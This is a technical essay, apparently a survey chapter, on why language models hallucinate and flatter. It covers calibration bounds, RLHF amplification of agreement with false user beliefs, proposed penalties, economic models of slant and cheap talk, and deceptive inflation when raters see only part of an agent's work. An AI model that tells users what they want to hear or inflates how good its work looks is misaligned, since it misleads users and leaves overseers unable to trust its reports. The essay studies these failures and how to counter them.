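Like the image theorem, the calibration bound describes a conflict between matching a distribution and being correct. A calibrated model that draws an unseen birthday at random behaves much like a restoration program that samples from the posterior. But the two conflicts have different causes. Image restoration faces the tradeoff even when the distribution of natural images is known exactly, because blur has destroyed information about the original. A language model that matched the real distribution of text exactly would never produce a falsehood, since real text contains only truths in this setting. Its conflict comes from learning that distribution from limited data, and shrinks as the missing mass does.

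A restoration program also has to return some image, while a language model can say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues therefore describe hallucinations as inevitable only for pretrained models. They point out that a system with a calculator and a fixed database of answers could abstain on everything else and never hallucinate. Such a system would be a poor model of text, however. In the birthday example, a model that abstains on the 20% of people it has never seen makes no errors, but its δ rises from 0 to about 0.20 because the real text gives those people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues also cite other researchers' theorems showing that, for many kinds of language, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

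Few users care whether a chatbot abstains as often as real text does. They are more likely to care about losing correct answers, and how many they lose depends on what the model has learned. Abstaining on unseen birthdays loses one lucky guess for every 364 errors it prevents, while abstaining on questions like the running example loses seven correct answers for every three errors it prevents.

Kalai and colleagues measured this tradeoff on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, using four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published scores with and without a penalty.

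| Model | Right, always using the first answer | Right, with the check | Wrong, always using the first answer | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

With the check, every model lost some correct answers but avoided a larger number of errors. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. On a test that only counts right answers, all four models score lower with the check, which gives developers a reason not to use it. When the questions stated a penalty, the check improved every model's score. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

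A model that could better estimate which of its answers were correct would lose fewer correct answers for each error it avoided, so this loss of correct answers isn't a theoretical minimum. These bounds also don't imply that a model must misreport a document it has been given. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for such errors, because a system that can check its answer against the document can discard any answer that goes beyond it. Karpowicz proves that a computer can perform such a check when the evidence meets certain conditions. An answer that passes the check is faithful to the evidence but not necessarily true.

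## Approval as a score on single answers

A chatbot will learn to discard unsupported claims, or to say "I don't know", only if its training rewards this, and the reward usually includes human approval. The tradeoff in the image theorem may not hold when approval replaces realism. Requiring more approval never raises the highest achievable faithfulness, but it may leave it unchanged. For images, requiring more realism lowers the achievable faithfulness because the most accurate outputs usually don't have the same distribution as genuine images. Approval doesn't require outputs to match any distribution, so a chatbot can get the highest possible average approval by always giving the rater's favorite reply, which may also be the most faithful one.

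### When two scores conflict

Let a(x, y) be the approval that reply y to prompt x receives, and let f(x, y) be its expected faithfulness given the evidence, for example minus its expected squared error. A policy gives reply y with probability π(y|x), so its average approval is

E[Σ π(y|x) a(x, y)],

where the sum runs over replies and the average E over prompts. Average faithfulness has the same form, with f in place of a. Both are linear in the policy, so mixing two policies averages their scores. The attainable set is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

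Suppose each prompt has finitely many possible replies and the policy can choose freely for each prompt. Then there is no strict conflict exactly when, for almost every prompt, some reply has both the highest approval and the highest faithfulness. ("Almost every" allows exceptions with a total probability of zero.)

If such replies exist, a policy that gives them is best on both measures. Conversely, a policy with the highest average approval must give only top-approval replies at almost every prompt, since moving probability from a worse reply to a better one would raise the average. The same holds for faithfulness. A policy that is best on both measures therefore gives only replies that are best on both at almost every prompt, so such replies must exist at those prompts.

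A strict conflict can still be tiny. Its size is the faithfulness lost by maximizing approval, averaged over all prompts. If the rater's favorite reply adds 0.09 to the squared error on 5% of prompts and nothing on the rest, the squared error rises by 0.0045 on average.

The condition assumes that the policy can give the best reply every time. If training limits how far the policy can diverge from the base model, approval and faithfulness can conflict even when one reply is best on both. Suppose a base model is equally likely to give a popular truth, a flattering falsehood or a dull truth, with approval scores of 1, 0.9 and 0. At an optimization pressure of β = 2, the trained policy gives the popular truth 51% of the time, the flattering falsehood 42% and the dull truth 7%. A policy trained for faithfulness under the same limit would give the dull truth more often than the falsehood.

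### The running example with two raters

In the running example, the evidence makes A 70% likely. Suppose one rater prefers a definite answer and another prefers the stated probability.

| Reply | Expected squared error | Approval from rater 1 | Approval from rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| "70% A" | 0.21 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| "B" | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

With rater 1, the conflict is strict. A system that says "A" with probability q and "70% A" otherwise has an approval of 0.8 + 0.2q and an error of 0.21 + 0.09q, so each extra 0.1 of approval adds 0.045 to the error. With rater 2, the evidence and the possible replies are the same, but "70% A" is best on both scores, so there is no conflict.

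The conflict depends on the error measure as much as on the rater. Under absolute error, "A" has an expected error of 0.30 and "70% A" has 0.42, because expected absolute error is lowest when the answer commits fully to the likelier option. The conflict then disappears for rater 1 and appears for rater 2.

Many reward models behave like rater 1. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. All five scored a plain wrong answer above the same wrong answer with the hedge. When only the correct answer carried the hedge, their accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. A vague hedge isn't a calibrated probability, so this is only a rough match to the example. The researchers partly corrected the bias by removing a component linked to hedging from the models'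 internal activations. The models then scored direct answers higher on questions they had originally ranked correctly, as before, but scored hedged answers higher on the others.

### Judges who compare distributions

The image theorem applies again if approval depends on a judge who compares the system's outputs as a whole with genuine text. A fixed detector of machine-written text does not do this, because it scores one text at a time. Its average score is therefore linear, and the condition above applies. If someone keeps retraining the detector on the system's latest outputs, the best detector changes with the policy. Its success rate is the maximum of many linear functions, which is convex but generally not linear. An ideal detector is the observer from the guessing game for images, so its success rate falls to 50% only if the outputs have the same distribution as human text.

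In the running example, a fixed detector that flags "70% A" would give a perfect score to a system that always says "A". A retrained detector would learn that "B" never appears, so the system would have to say "B" on 30% of questions to avoid detection.

A reward model can respond to style. Fein and colleagues found weak correlations, about 0.1 on average, between rewards and how typical a text was of a particular language model. But the reward models still score each text separately, so a system can repeat one well-liked phrasing without penalty.

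### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues apply the same linear framework to sycophancy. They ask how often a model endorses a false belief that the user states or implies in the prompt, so faithfulness here means faithfulness to the truth. They assume that training reaches the ideal policy described earlier, which multiplies each reply's base probability by exp(βr), where r is the reply's reward, and then rescales the results.

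Let g be any property of a reply, such as whether it agrees with the user. Then

change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / E[exp(βr)],

where the covariance and the average run over the base model's replies. The identity takes one line to derive. Under the trained policy, the average of g is E[g exp(βr)] / E[exp(βr)], and subtracting the base model's average of g leaves the covariance in the numerator. Training therefore makes agreement more common exactly when agreeing replies tend to have higher weights exp(βr) than correcting ones.

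If the base model agrees with probability p, and the average weights of agreeing and correcting replies are m₁ and m₀, the trained model agrees with probability

p m₁ / (p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀).

Suppose the base model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, β is 2, and every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correcting reply. The ratio m₁/m₀ is e², or about 7.4, so the odds of agreement rise from 0.25 to 1.85, and the probability rises from 20% to 65%. If agreeing replies instead score one point less, the odds fall by the same factor and the probability drops to 3%.

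| β | Agreement if the reward gap is +1 | Agreement if the gap is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 8% |
| 2 | 65% | 3% |
| 4 | 93% | 0.5% |

Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly vanishes when the base model is already confident in its answer, but this is true only under moderate pressure. With a gap of +1, a model that initially agrees 1% of the time agrees 7% of the time at β = 2 and 60% of the time at β = 5.

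When rewards vary within each group, as they usually do, the direction of the change can depend on β. Under weak enough pressure, the group with the higher average reward becomes more common, but under strong pressure a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while one in twenty correcting replies scores 4 and the rest score 0. Agreeing replies have the higher average, 1 against 0.2. Starting from 20%, agreement rises to 24% at β = 0.5 but falls to 16% at β = 1 and 1% at β = 2.

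This example also shows that amplification and strict conflict can each occur without the other. The rare correcting reply has the highest reward and is true, so there is no strict conflict, yet light training still makes the model more sycophantic. If the rare high scores went to agreeing replies instead, there would be a strict conflict even though light training would reduce sycophancy.

For best-of-N selection, the change in the average of g is

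N Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of the base model's replies whose reward is no higher than that of the reply in question. A reply wins if none of the other N − 1 draws beats it, which has a probability of U^(N−1), and it can be any of the N draws. Choosing the best of four raises agreement from 20% to 59%, as in the earlier best-of-N example, if every agreeing reply outranks every correcting one, and lowers it to 0.16% if the ranking is reversed. In the example with rare high scores, agreement rises to 52% with four draws but falls to 7% with 64, because a larger sample usually contains one of the rare replies.

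### From comparisons to a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the comparisons used to fit the reward model. They focus on mixed pairs, in which one reply agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. For each mixed pair, they take the log odds that labelers pick the agreeing reply, then call the average over pairs the bias. If labelers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model fits them perfectly, the average reward gap equals this bias.

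If labelers pick the agreeing reply 73% of the time in every mixed pair, the bias and the reward gap are both 1. At β = 2, that preference raises agreement from 20% to 65%. If they pick it only 27% of the time, agreement falls to 3%. A slight preference of 52% raises agreement only to 23% at β = 2, but to 55% at β = 20. Strong optimization can therefore make a model very sycophantic even when labelers are almost neutral.

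How often agreement wins may not show whether weak optimization would increase it, because rare one-sided losses weigh heavily in the average of log-odds. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the bias, which is the average log-odds, is −0.09, so weak optimization would reduce agreement.

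Labelers' actual choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry model either. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four replies in which the bias is +0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07. They also prove that a large enough bias guarantees a positive gap. If all the true and fitted probabilities for mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the fitted ones are off by three percentage points on average, a bias above 0.33 is enough. Labelers who picked the agreeing reply 58% of the time in every mixed pair would just reach that threshold.

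Labelers might favor agreement because it feels supportive, because they share the user's misconception, or because they lack the information to spot the error. They may also have rational grounds for favoring it. If labelers often share the misconception, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models.

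The theorem does not establish whether real labelers favor or disfavor agreeable replies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human comparisons. They calculated a margin by taking the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable reply and subtracting the share in which raters preferred the less agreeable one. A positive margin means that raters tended to prefer agreement.

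| Source of comparisons | Margin, all claims | Margin, false moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The column for all claims includes true ones, where agreement is appropriate and the overall margins were often largest. The column for false claims is closer to the quantity in the theorem, and the sign of its margins depends on the dataset. These margins count wins and losses, not log-odds in mixed pairs, so they don't determine the bias. But they suggest that training on one group's ratings could increase sycophancy where training on another's would reduce it.

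### Testing the prediction

The covariance identity holds for any reward, so experiments can't refute it, but they can show how often a positive reward gap occurs and whether a gap measured on one set of replies predicts the effect of optimization on another. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure" or, after a first answer, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored the replies with public reward models.

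The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on a minority of prompts, roughly 30% to 40%. Such cases were slightly more common with "Are you sure?". The share was similar for three reward models of different designs, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

For the sign test, they split the prompts by the direction of the reward gap and applied best-of-N selection to replies from a different model, which wasn't instructed to agree with or correct the user. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one, as predicted. A public model was also more sycophantic across all the prompts after reinforcement learning than before it, but that comparison doesn't isolate the reward gap as the cause.

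The 30% to 40% figure is less reliable than the sign test. The researchers produced the two kinds of reply by giving the writing model opposite instructions, so the agreeing replies may also have sounded more encouraging or less hesitant. Part of the gap may therefore reflect a preference for that style. The researchers also didn't control for the length of the replies.

### The smallest penalty that stops amplification

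Removing the bias from human comparisons is often infeasible, so Shapira and colleagues look for the smallest correction during training. They require that the trained model agree with false beliefs no more often than the base model does. Among all policies that satisfy this, they choose the one with the least KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF policy. They prove that there is exactly one such policy, and that developers can obtain it by subtracting

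λ = max(0, (1/β) log(m₁/m₀))

from the reward of every agreeing reply to a prompt with a false belief. The penalty multiplies m₁ by exp(−βλ), and this value of λ makes the result equal to m₀, so agreement stays at its base rate. It doesn't change the relative probabilities among agreeing replies or among correcting ones.

In the worked case with a gap of +1, λ is 1 and agreement falls from 65% back to 20%. With a gap of −1, λ is 0 and agreement stays at 3%. The correction prevents amplification but leaves the base model's own errors in place. It also lowers approval, with the average reward falling from 0.65 to 0.20 if agreeing replies score 1 and correcting ones score 0. The penalty makes the policy more faithful but does not remove the conflict between approval and faithfulness.

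Setting a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds agreement at the base rate on average. Both kinds of penalty require knowing which beliefs are false and a reliable way to detect agreement. Detection is hard when agreement is implicit, and a model under strong optimization may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Agreement may also be hard to separate from useful information. When Fein and colleagues tried to remove the agreement signal from reward models, they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems.

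Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) found that a similar one helped. The study fitted a reward model that combines scores for named behaviors to the preferences of a Gemma model guided by Claude's constitution. The fitted model rewarded sycophancy, although the constitution discourages it. A larger penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced the difference between its ratings when users said they liked some content and when they said they disliked it. Some difference remained, partly because the sycophancy scores were imprecise.

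### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Another option is to stop using approval as the reward. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, adapt the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method for eliciting honest survey answers when nobody can check them. They use it to elicit the model's own belief. During training, the model reads the user's opinion and then answers the same true-or-false question 64 times. Each time, it also predicts what percentage of people would answer "true", and the method treats this as a forecast of the 64 answers.

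The reward for each response combines an information score and a prediction score. The information score is the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's actual share in the group and its predicted share, which is the geometric mean of the group's forecasts. This score is positive when the answer is more common than the group predicted. The prediction score subtracts the KL divergence between the actual shares and the response's own forecast, so accurate forecasts lose less.

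Suppose the user insists that a claim is true, 48 of the 64 responses agree, and every response predicted that 85% would. "True" has a 75% share, less than predicted, while "false" has 25% against a predicted 15%. With the prediction score included, each "true" earns −0.16 and each "false" earns +0.48. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer. If every response had predicted 60% instead, "true" would have earned more than "false", so the method depends on good forecasts.

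Mytsyk and colleagues assume that each response either reports the model's belief or, with a fixed probability, repeats the user's opinion. If the forecasts are optimal under this assumption, an honest answer gets a higher reward on average than a sycophantic one in a large enough group. They also prove that if all the responses follow some other rule for choosing answers, their information scores can't exceed the honest level. But reporting the opposite of every belief gets the same reward as honesty, and a unanimous group that predicted its own unanimity gives the model nothing to learn from. Because the result is an average over questions, the honest answer may not get the higher reward on a particular one. They do not prove that training on this reward reduces sycophancy.

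In tests on SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, the share of answers that changed when the prompt included the user's opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. With the same ordinary prompt, the share rose by 0.7 to 3 percentage points on three other small models. It fell by 9 points on a fourth, but the researchers had selected that model's version by hand, using the correct answers. All five models held their positions longer in multi-turn conversations, though only three of these overall improvements were statistically significant.

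The method needs no correct answers for training, but it used about 80 times as much computation as two methods that need them. One of those two reduced the share of changed answers to 1%. In another test, the prediction score alone reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full reward, even though that score doesn't favor honest answers over sycophantic ones, so the theorem may not explain the improvement.

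If the model's belief is wrong, the method can preserve the error. The study shows that developers can sometimes train for honesty without asking for approval, but it didn't measure whether users liked the resulting answers, so it leaves open how much approval developers lose.

### Raters who disagree

So far, each reply to a prompt has had one approval score. But raters disagree, and developers usually fit a single reward model to all their choices. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that the resulting policy may not even maximize average satisfaction. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average satisfaction to the trained policy's average. A value of 1 means the policy always achieves the highest possible average. This measure is unrelated to distortion in the image papers.

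A single choice reveals little about how strongly a rater feels. Suppose 20% of raters value one reply at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 80% value that reply at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. Each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model, with the difference in value multiplied by 5. The minority picks the first reply over another 99% of the time, and the majority does so 38% of the time. Overall, it wins half of its comparisons, as every other reply does. But its average value is 0.20, against 0.08 for the others, and a method that uses only one choice per rater can't identify it as the best on average.

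In general, if k is the number that multiplies the differences in value, no method that sees one comparison per rater can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

when there are many possible replies. That is about 2.5 for k = 5. RLHF can do worse. For large k, its distortion is at least about k, and it can grow exponentially with k if the policy must stay close to a base model whose usual replies differ from those that raters mostly compare. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons.

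*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends that guarantee to overlapping groups of users when the system knows which groups each user belongs to. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with the paper's method and 1.28 with Nash learning. The distortion approaches 1 for a group whose members nearly all share a favorite reply, provided the system can always give that reply. Otherwise, a developer who accepts less faithful answers in exchange for a higher learned reward may not get more satisfied users.

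## Why a rational judge can reward agreement

Raters can favor agreement without being biased or careless. *PARROT* (2025), a sycophancy benchmark, summarizes work by Sharma and colleagues in which preference models trained on human comparisons gave extra weight to answers that match users' beliefs. Biased raters could cause this, but so could raters who reason correctly and can't check the answer. Economists have studied the second possibility since the 1980s, in models where an informed source reports to a judge.

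### A reputation for being right

In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), Gentzkow and Shapiro model a news outlet and its audience. A high-quality outlet sees the truth and reports it, while an ordinary one has imperfect evidence and can report what it likes. The audience wants the truth, doesn't know which kind of outlet it is reading, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An ordinary outlet gains future customers if the audience thinks it is high-quality. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that an ordinary outlet will therefore slant its reports toward what the audience already believes, even though this can leave everyone worse off.

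In a small example, a question has two possible answers, A and B, and everyone starts out thinking A is 60% likely. A good source is always right, while a weak source has evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. The two kinds of source are equally common, and the judge expects both to report honestly.

1. A good source says "A" 60% of the time. A weak one says it 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of the time.
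2. After hearing "A", the judge's belief that the source is good is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.54), or 53%. After hearing "B", it is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.46), or 47%.
3. A weak source whose evidence favors B should think B 61% likely. It still gains six percentage points of reputation by saying "A".

The judge is reasoning correctly. Good sources are right more often, and A is the right answer more often than B, so answering "A" is slight evidence that a source is good.

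Now suppose the judge later learns the truth with probability v. A wrong report then exposes the source as weak, and a right one raises the belief that it is good to 1/1.7, or 59%. For the weak source whose evidence favors B, the expected reputation is

- 0.526(1 − v) + 0.230v if it says "A", and
- 0.465(1 − v) + 0.358v if it says "B".

Honesty is the better strategy when v is above 0.32. This threshold depends heavily on how strongly the judge initially favors A.

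| Prior for A | Chance that B is right when the weak source's evidence favors it | Checking needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | none |
| 55% | 66% | 14% |
| 60% | 61% | 32% |
| 65% | 56% | 58% |

There is no conflict at 50%, because neither answer helps the source's reputation more than the other. The conflict also disappears above 70%, because A is then the more likely answer whatever evidence the weak source has, so "A" is its honest best guess. Gentzkow and Shapiro likewise predict less slant when audiences get independent evidence about the truth, and they find that competition between independently owned outlets can also reduce it.

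### If the judge expects slant

The calculation assumes that the judge always expects honest reporting. It therefore shows when honesty can last, but not how much a source will slant its reports when honesty can't last, because a judge who expects weak sources to lean toward A will give a source less credit for reporting "A".

If no one checks the reports, weak sources gain from slanting toward "A" until they say "A" in 13% of the cases where their evidence favors B. They then say "A" 60% of the time overall, just as good sources do, so a report is no longer evidence of a source's quality. If they slanted further, "A" would become a sign of a weak source. Slanting in 13% of these cases raises a weak source's error rate from 30% to 31.3%.

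That stopping point is the realism condition from image restoration, with the judge as the ideal observer. A weak source passes for a good one when its reports have the same distribution as the correct answers, but it loses some accuracy by matching that distribution.

### Pay that depends on the supervisor's opinion

A judge may also have an opinion and use it to grade the source. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) considers a firm that wants a worker to put effort into finding something out. The firm can't measure the result objectively, so it bases pay on a supervisor's evaluation, which compares the worker's report with what the supervisor has found. Prendergast shows that a worker who has some idea of what the supervisor thinks will shift the report toward that opinion. In the model, this incentive comes entirely from the firm's need to reward effort, not from anyone's liking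 for flattery.

Suppose A and B are equally likely, and the worker and the supervisor each do independent research that is right 70% of the time. The worker gets a bonus if their answers agree. A worker who finds A and reports it has a 58% chance of matching the supervisor, while one who did no research has only a 50% chance. So far, the bonus rewards both effort and honesty.

Then the worker hears a rumor that the supervisor favors B, and such rumors are right 80% of the time. The chance that "A" will match the supervisor's opinion falls to 26%, so the worker reports B. Yet the worker should still think A is 59% likely, even after counting the supervisor's probable opinion as evidence. The worker will follow any rumor that is right more than 58% of the time. The worker's research then never changes the report, so the bonus no longer rewards effort either.

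Fixed pay would remove workers' reason to conform, but also their reason to do the research. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest.

Ewerhart and Schmitz dispute that this choice is necessary. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, they show that an optimally designed "integrity contract" gets the worker to both exert effort and report truthfully. In the example above, the firm could ask the worker for the probability that the supervisor favors A and pay by a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities. The worker should then answer 85% if the research and the rumor both point to A, 74% if only the rumor does, 26% if only the research does and 15% if neither does. Each answer reveals what the worker found, and large enough rewards for accuracy make the research worth doing. The conflict in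 this example therefore comes from paying for a simple match, since the supervisor's ignorance of the truth alone doesn't force it.

### Cheap talk

In the yes-men model, the source tells the judge what the judge expects to hear. A source may instead want to move the judge in a particular direction, and a rational judge who knows this will discount its reports. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the founding paper on "cheap talk", works out how much information the source can still convey. Cheap talk means messages that have no direct effect on payoffs and that the receiver can't verify.

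A sender learns a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action. In the standard example, every number is equally likely. The receiver wants the action to equal the number, and the sender wants it to be higher by b, a bias they both know. Each one's loss is the squared distance between the chosen action and the one they prefer. If the receiver believed every report, the sender would add b to each one, so full honesty can't be an equilibrium.

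Crawford and Sobel prove that in every equilibrium (a state where neither side gains by changing its behavior alone), the sender in effect reports only which interval the number lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repairs errors in the original proof, and the theorem still holds. *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes by Wolitzky (2024), derives the intervals for this example. At the boundary between two intervals, the sender must be indifferent between the two resulting actions, which makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. So N intervals fit between 0 and 1 only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

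With b = 0.1, the sender can convey only whether the number is below or above 0.3, and the receiver responds with 0.15 or 0.65. A sender who sees exactly 0.3 prefers an action of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses.

| Sender's bias b | Most intervals possible | Receiver's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0.083 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
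| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |

The loss of information hurts the sender as well. At b = 0.1 the sender's average loss is 0.041, but it would be only 0.010 if the sender reported honestly and the receiver believed the report. Honest reporting would be better for both, but the sender can't credibly promise it. The theorem therefore doesn't describe a tradeoff in which one side can gain only at the other's expense.

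Small biases can also be harmless when only a few answers are possible. If the number can only be 0, ¼, ½ or ¾, a sender with a bias below ⅛ has no reason to lie, because claiming the next value up would overshoot the sender's preferred answer by more than the truth falls short of it. With a bias of 3/16, a sender who sees 0 prefers to claim ¼, so the sender won't always be honest.

It is harder for a receiver to learn from a sender who wants the same action regardless of the truth. If the receiver can only choose yes or no and the sender always wants yes, no equilibrium conveys any information. The sender can still convey information by comparing options. Wolitzky gives an example, due to Chakraborty and Harbaugh, of a seller with two goods who gains equally from selling either. The seller has no reason to lie about which good is better, and telling the buyer which one is raises the chance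 of a sale from ½ to ⅔.

Even a sender who wants nearly what the receiver wants may not recommend the best option. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) study an agent who recommends one of several projects to a principal. The agent shares the principal's preferences, except that it ignores the value to the principal of choosing no project. When that value is moderate, the agent leans toward projects that look better to the principal once recommended, even when a different one would be better for both. A chatbot would be in a similar position if users gave up on it after an unfamiliar but correct answer.

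### A known policy can still exaggerate

A developer might try to avoid cheap talk by fixing a policy and publishing it, so that users know how often each reply is wrong. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. Committing to a policy solves the problem in the squared-loss example, because the sender's best policy is then full honesty.

The answer is different for other payoffs. Wolitzky presents an example by Lipnowski and Ravid, restated here in terms of an adviser. Half the clients need a basic plan and half need a premium plan, and the adviser knows which plan each client needs. A client buys a plan only if it is at least 75% likely to be the right one. The adviser earns 1 for each basic plan sold and 2 for each premium plan.

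An honest adviser earns 1.5 per client on average. An adviser who also recommends the premium plan to a third of the clients who need the basic one earns 1.67. Premium recommendations are then right exactly 75% of the time, which is just often enough for rational clients who know the policy to follow them. Any more exaggeration would stop those sales. The adviser's best policy therefore misleads one client in six, so reward and faithfulness to the truth strictly conflict. If clients couldn't rely on the adviser to keep to the policy, the adviser could earn no more than 1, which is less than an honest adviser earns.

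### Which assumptions fit a trained model

These models assume that the source gains from the judge's approval, which fits a language model trained on ratings even if the model doesn't want anything. Suppose a labeler who can't check the answer scores each reply by the probability that a good source wrote it, so that "A" scores 0.53 and "B" scores 0.47. If the base model wrongly says "A" on 20% of the prompts where its evidence favors B, training under the usual penalty raises this rate to 22% at β = 2, 46% at β = 20 and 99% at β = 100. Optimization pressure thus leads the model to conform, as strategic calculation leads the news outlet to. This can happen only if the base model sometimes gives the conforming answer and the prompt contains some clue to what the rater believes.

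Such clues are common because chatbot users often state their opinions outright, whereas the worker in Prendergast's model has to guess the supervisor's. If the same user then rates the reply, a policy can match the rater's opinion without using any evidence.

The assumption that the judge adapts fits this kind of training less well. A rational audience would anticipate the slant, and in the example the slant would stop at 13%. A fixed reward model, like a fixed detector of machine-written text, doesn't adapt. The calculation with fixed expectations, which is only a first step in the economic analysis, therefore describes the training more accurately. Under strong enough pressure, the system always says "A" and its error rate rises to 40%, compared with 31.3% when the judge adapts. Collecting new ratings during training would bring the system closer to the case with an adapting judge, provided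 the labelers notice the change.

Reputation is a poor fit too. A labeler who compares two anonymous replies isn't deciding whether to trust their author in the future, and the model doesn't carry a reputation from one comparison to the next. The company that sells the model does have a reputation, which can influence the model if the company trains it on users' ratings or on how often they return. For labelers, the argument needs only the weaker assumption that they reward replies that seem competent, though none of the theorems establishes this.

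Conformity also doesn't require a trained model to have the correct answer and withhold it. The reputation model predicts the most conformity where the evidence is weak. With a prior of 60%, a source certain of B would gain from honesty once the chance of checking exceeded 9%, compared with 32% for the weak source. Studies of sycophancy often exclude such uncertain cases. For example, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) analyzes only questions that the model answers correctly when asked neutrally, to separate sycophancy from ignorance. This makes the measurement cleaner, but it leaves out the questions where a rational judge's approval gives the strongest incentive to answer against the evidence.

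Developers can also penalize false statements directly. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* analyzes a similar penalty for a sender with an upward bias. The sender still inflates its claims, and however large the penalty, the receiver can't fully distinguish between cases at the top of the scale. A receiver who knows how much inflation to expect can correct for it on average, but a user who takes the claims literally will overestimate.

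## When the rater sees less than the system

In the economic models, the judge knows the source's report and perhaps some evidence from elsewhere. People who rate AI agents usually see part of the work, such as a log or the finished files, but the system that did the work saw much more. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF rewards in this situation. It compares how good the work looks to the rater with how good it is, so its standard is the truth, while later results in this section use the system's own belief.

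### How good the work looks

At each step of a task, the system sees the full state of its environment, including every file and error message, and chooses an action. The resulting sequence of states has a true value to the rater, called its return. The rater sees only an observation of each state, and uses these observations to assign a probability to each sequence of states that could have produced them. These probabilities are the rater's belief, which doesn't have to be accurate. When comparing two pieces of work, the rater follows the Bradley-Terry model, using each one's average return under this belief.

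Standard RLHF assumes the rater saw everything. If so, enough comparisons determine the return of every sequence up to a constant, and the policy with the highest learned reward is the best one. If the rater saw less, the reward model learns the apparent return, which is the return the rater expects after seeing the observations. Training then favors the policy whose work looks best on average. Lang and colleagues show that the same problem affects direct preference optimization, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

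The overestimation error of a piece of work is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which its apparent return falls short of its true return, or zero if it doesn't. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy, normally the one with the highest true return.

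- **Deceptive inflation** means that a policy has a higher overestimation error than the reference policy and also a higher apparent return.
- **Overjustification** means that a policy has a lower underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower true return.

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets with an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning next steps. Spending the full hour on last week's work would give the adviser a more accurate picture of it, but leave no time to plan. Neither definition requires the student, or an AI system, to intend to mislead anyone.

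### The partial-observation theorem

Lang and colleagues' Theorem 4.5 assumes that each state always produces the same observation. It compares a policy that has the highest apparent return but not the highest true return with one that has the highest true return but not the highest apparent return. The first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the second.

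The proof takes four steps.

1. For any piece of work, at least one of the two errors is zero. The overestimation error minus the underestimation error therefore equals the apparent return minus the true return.
2. The same equation holds for a policy's averages.
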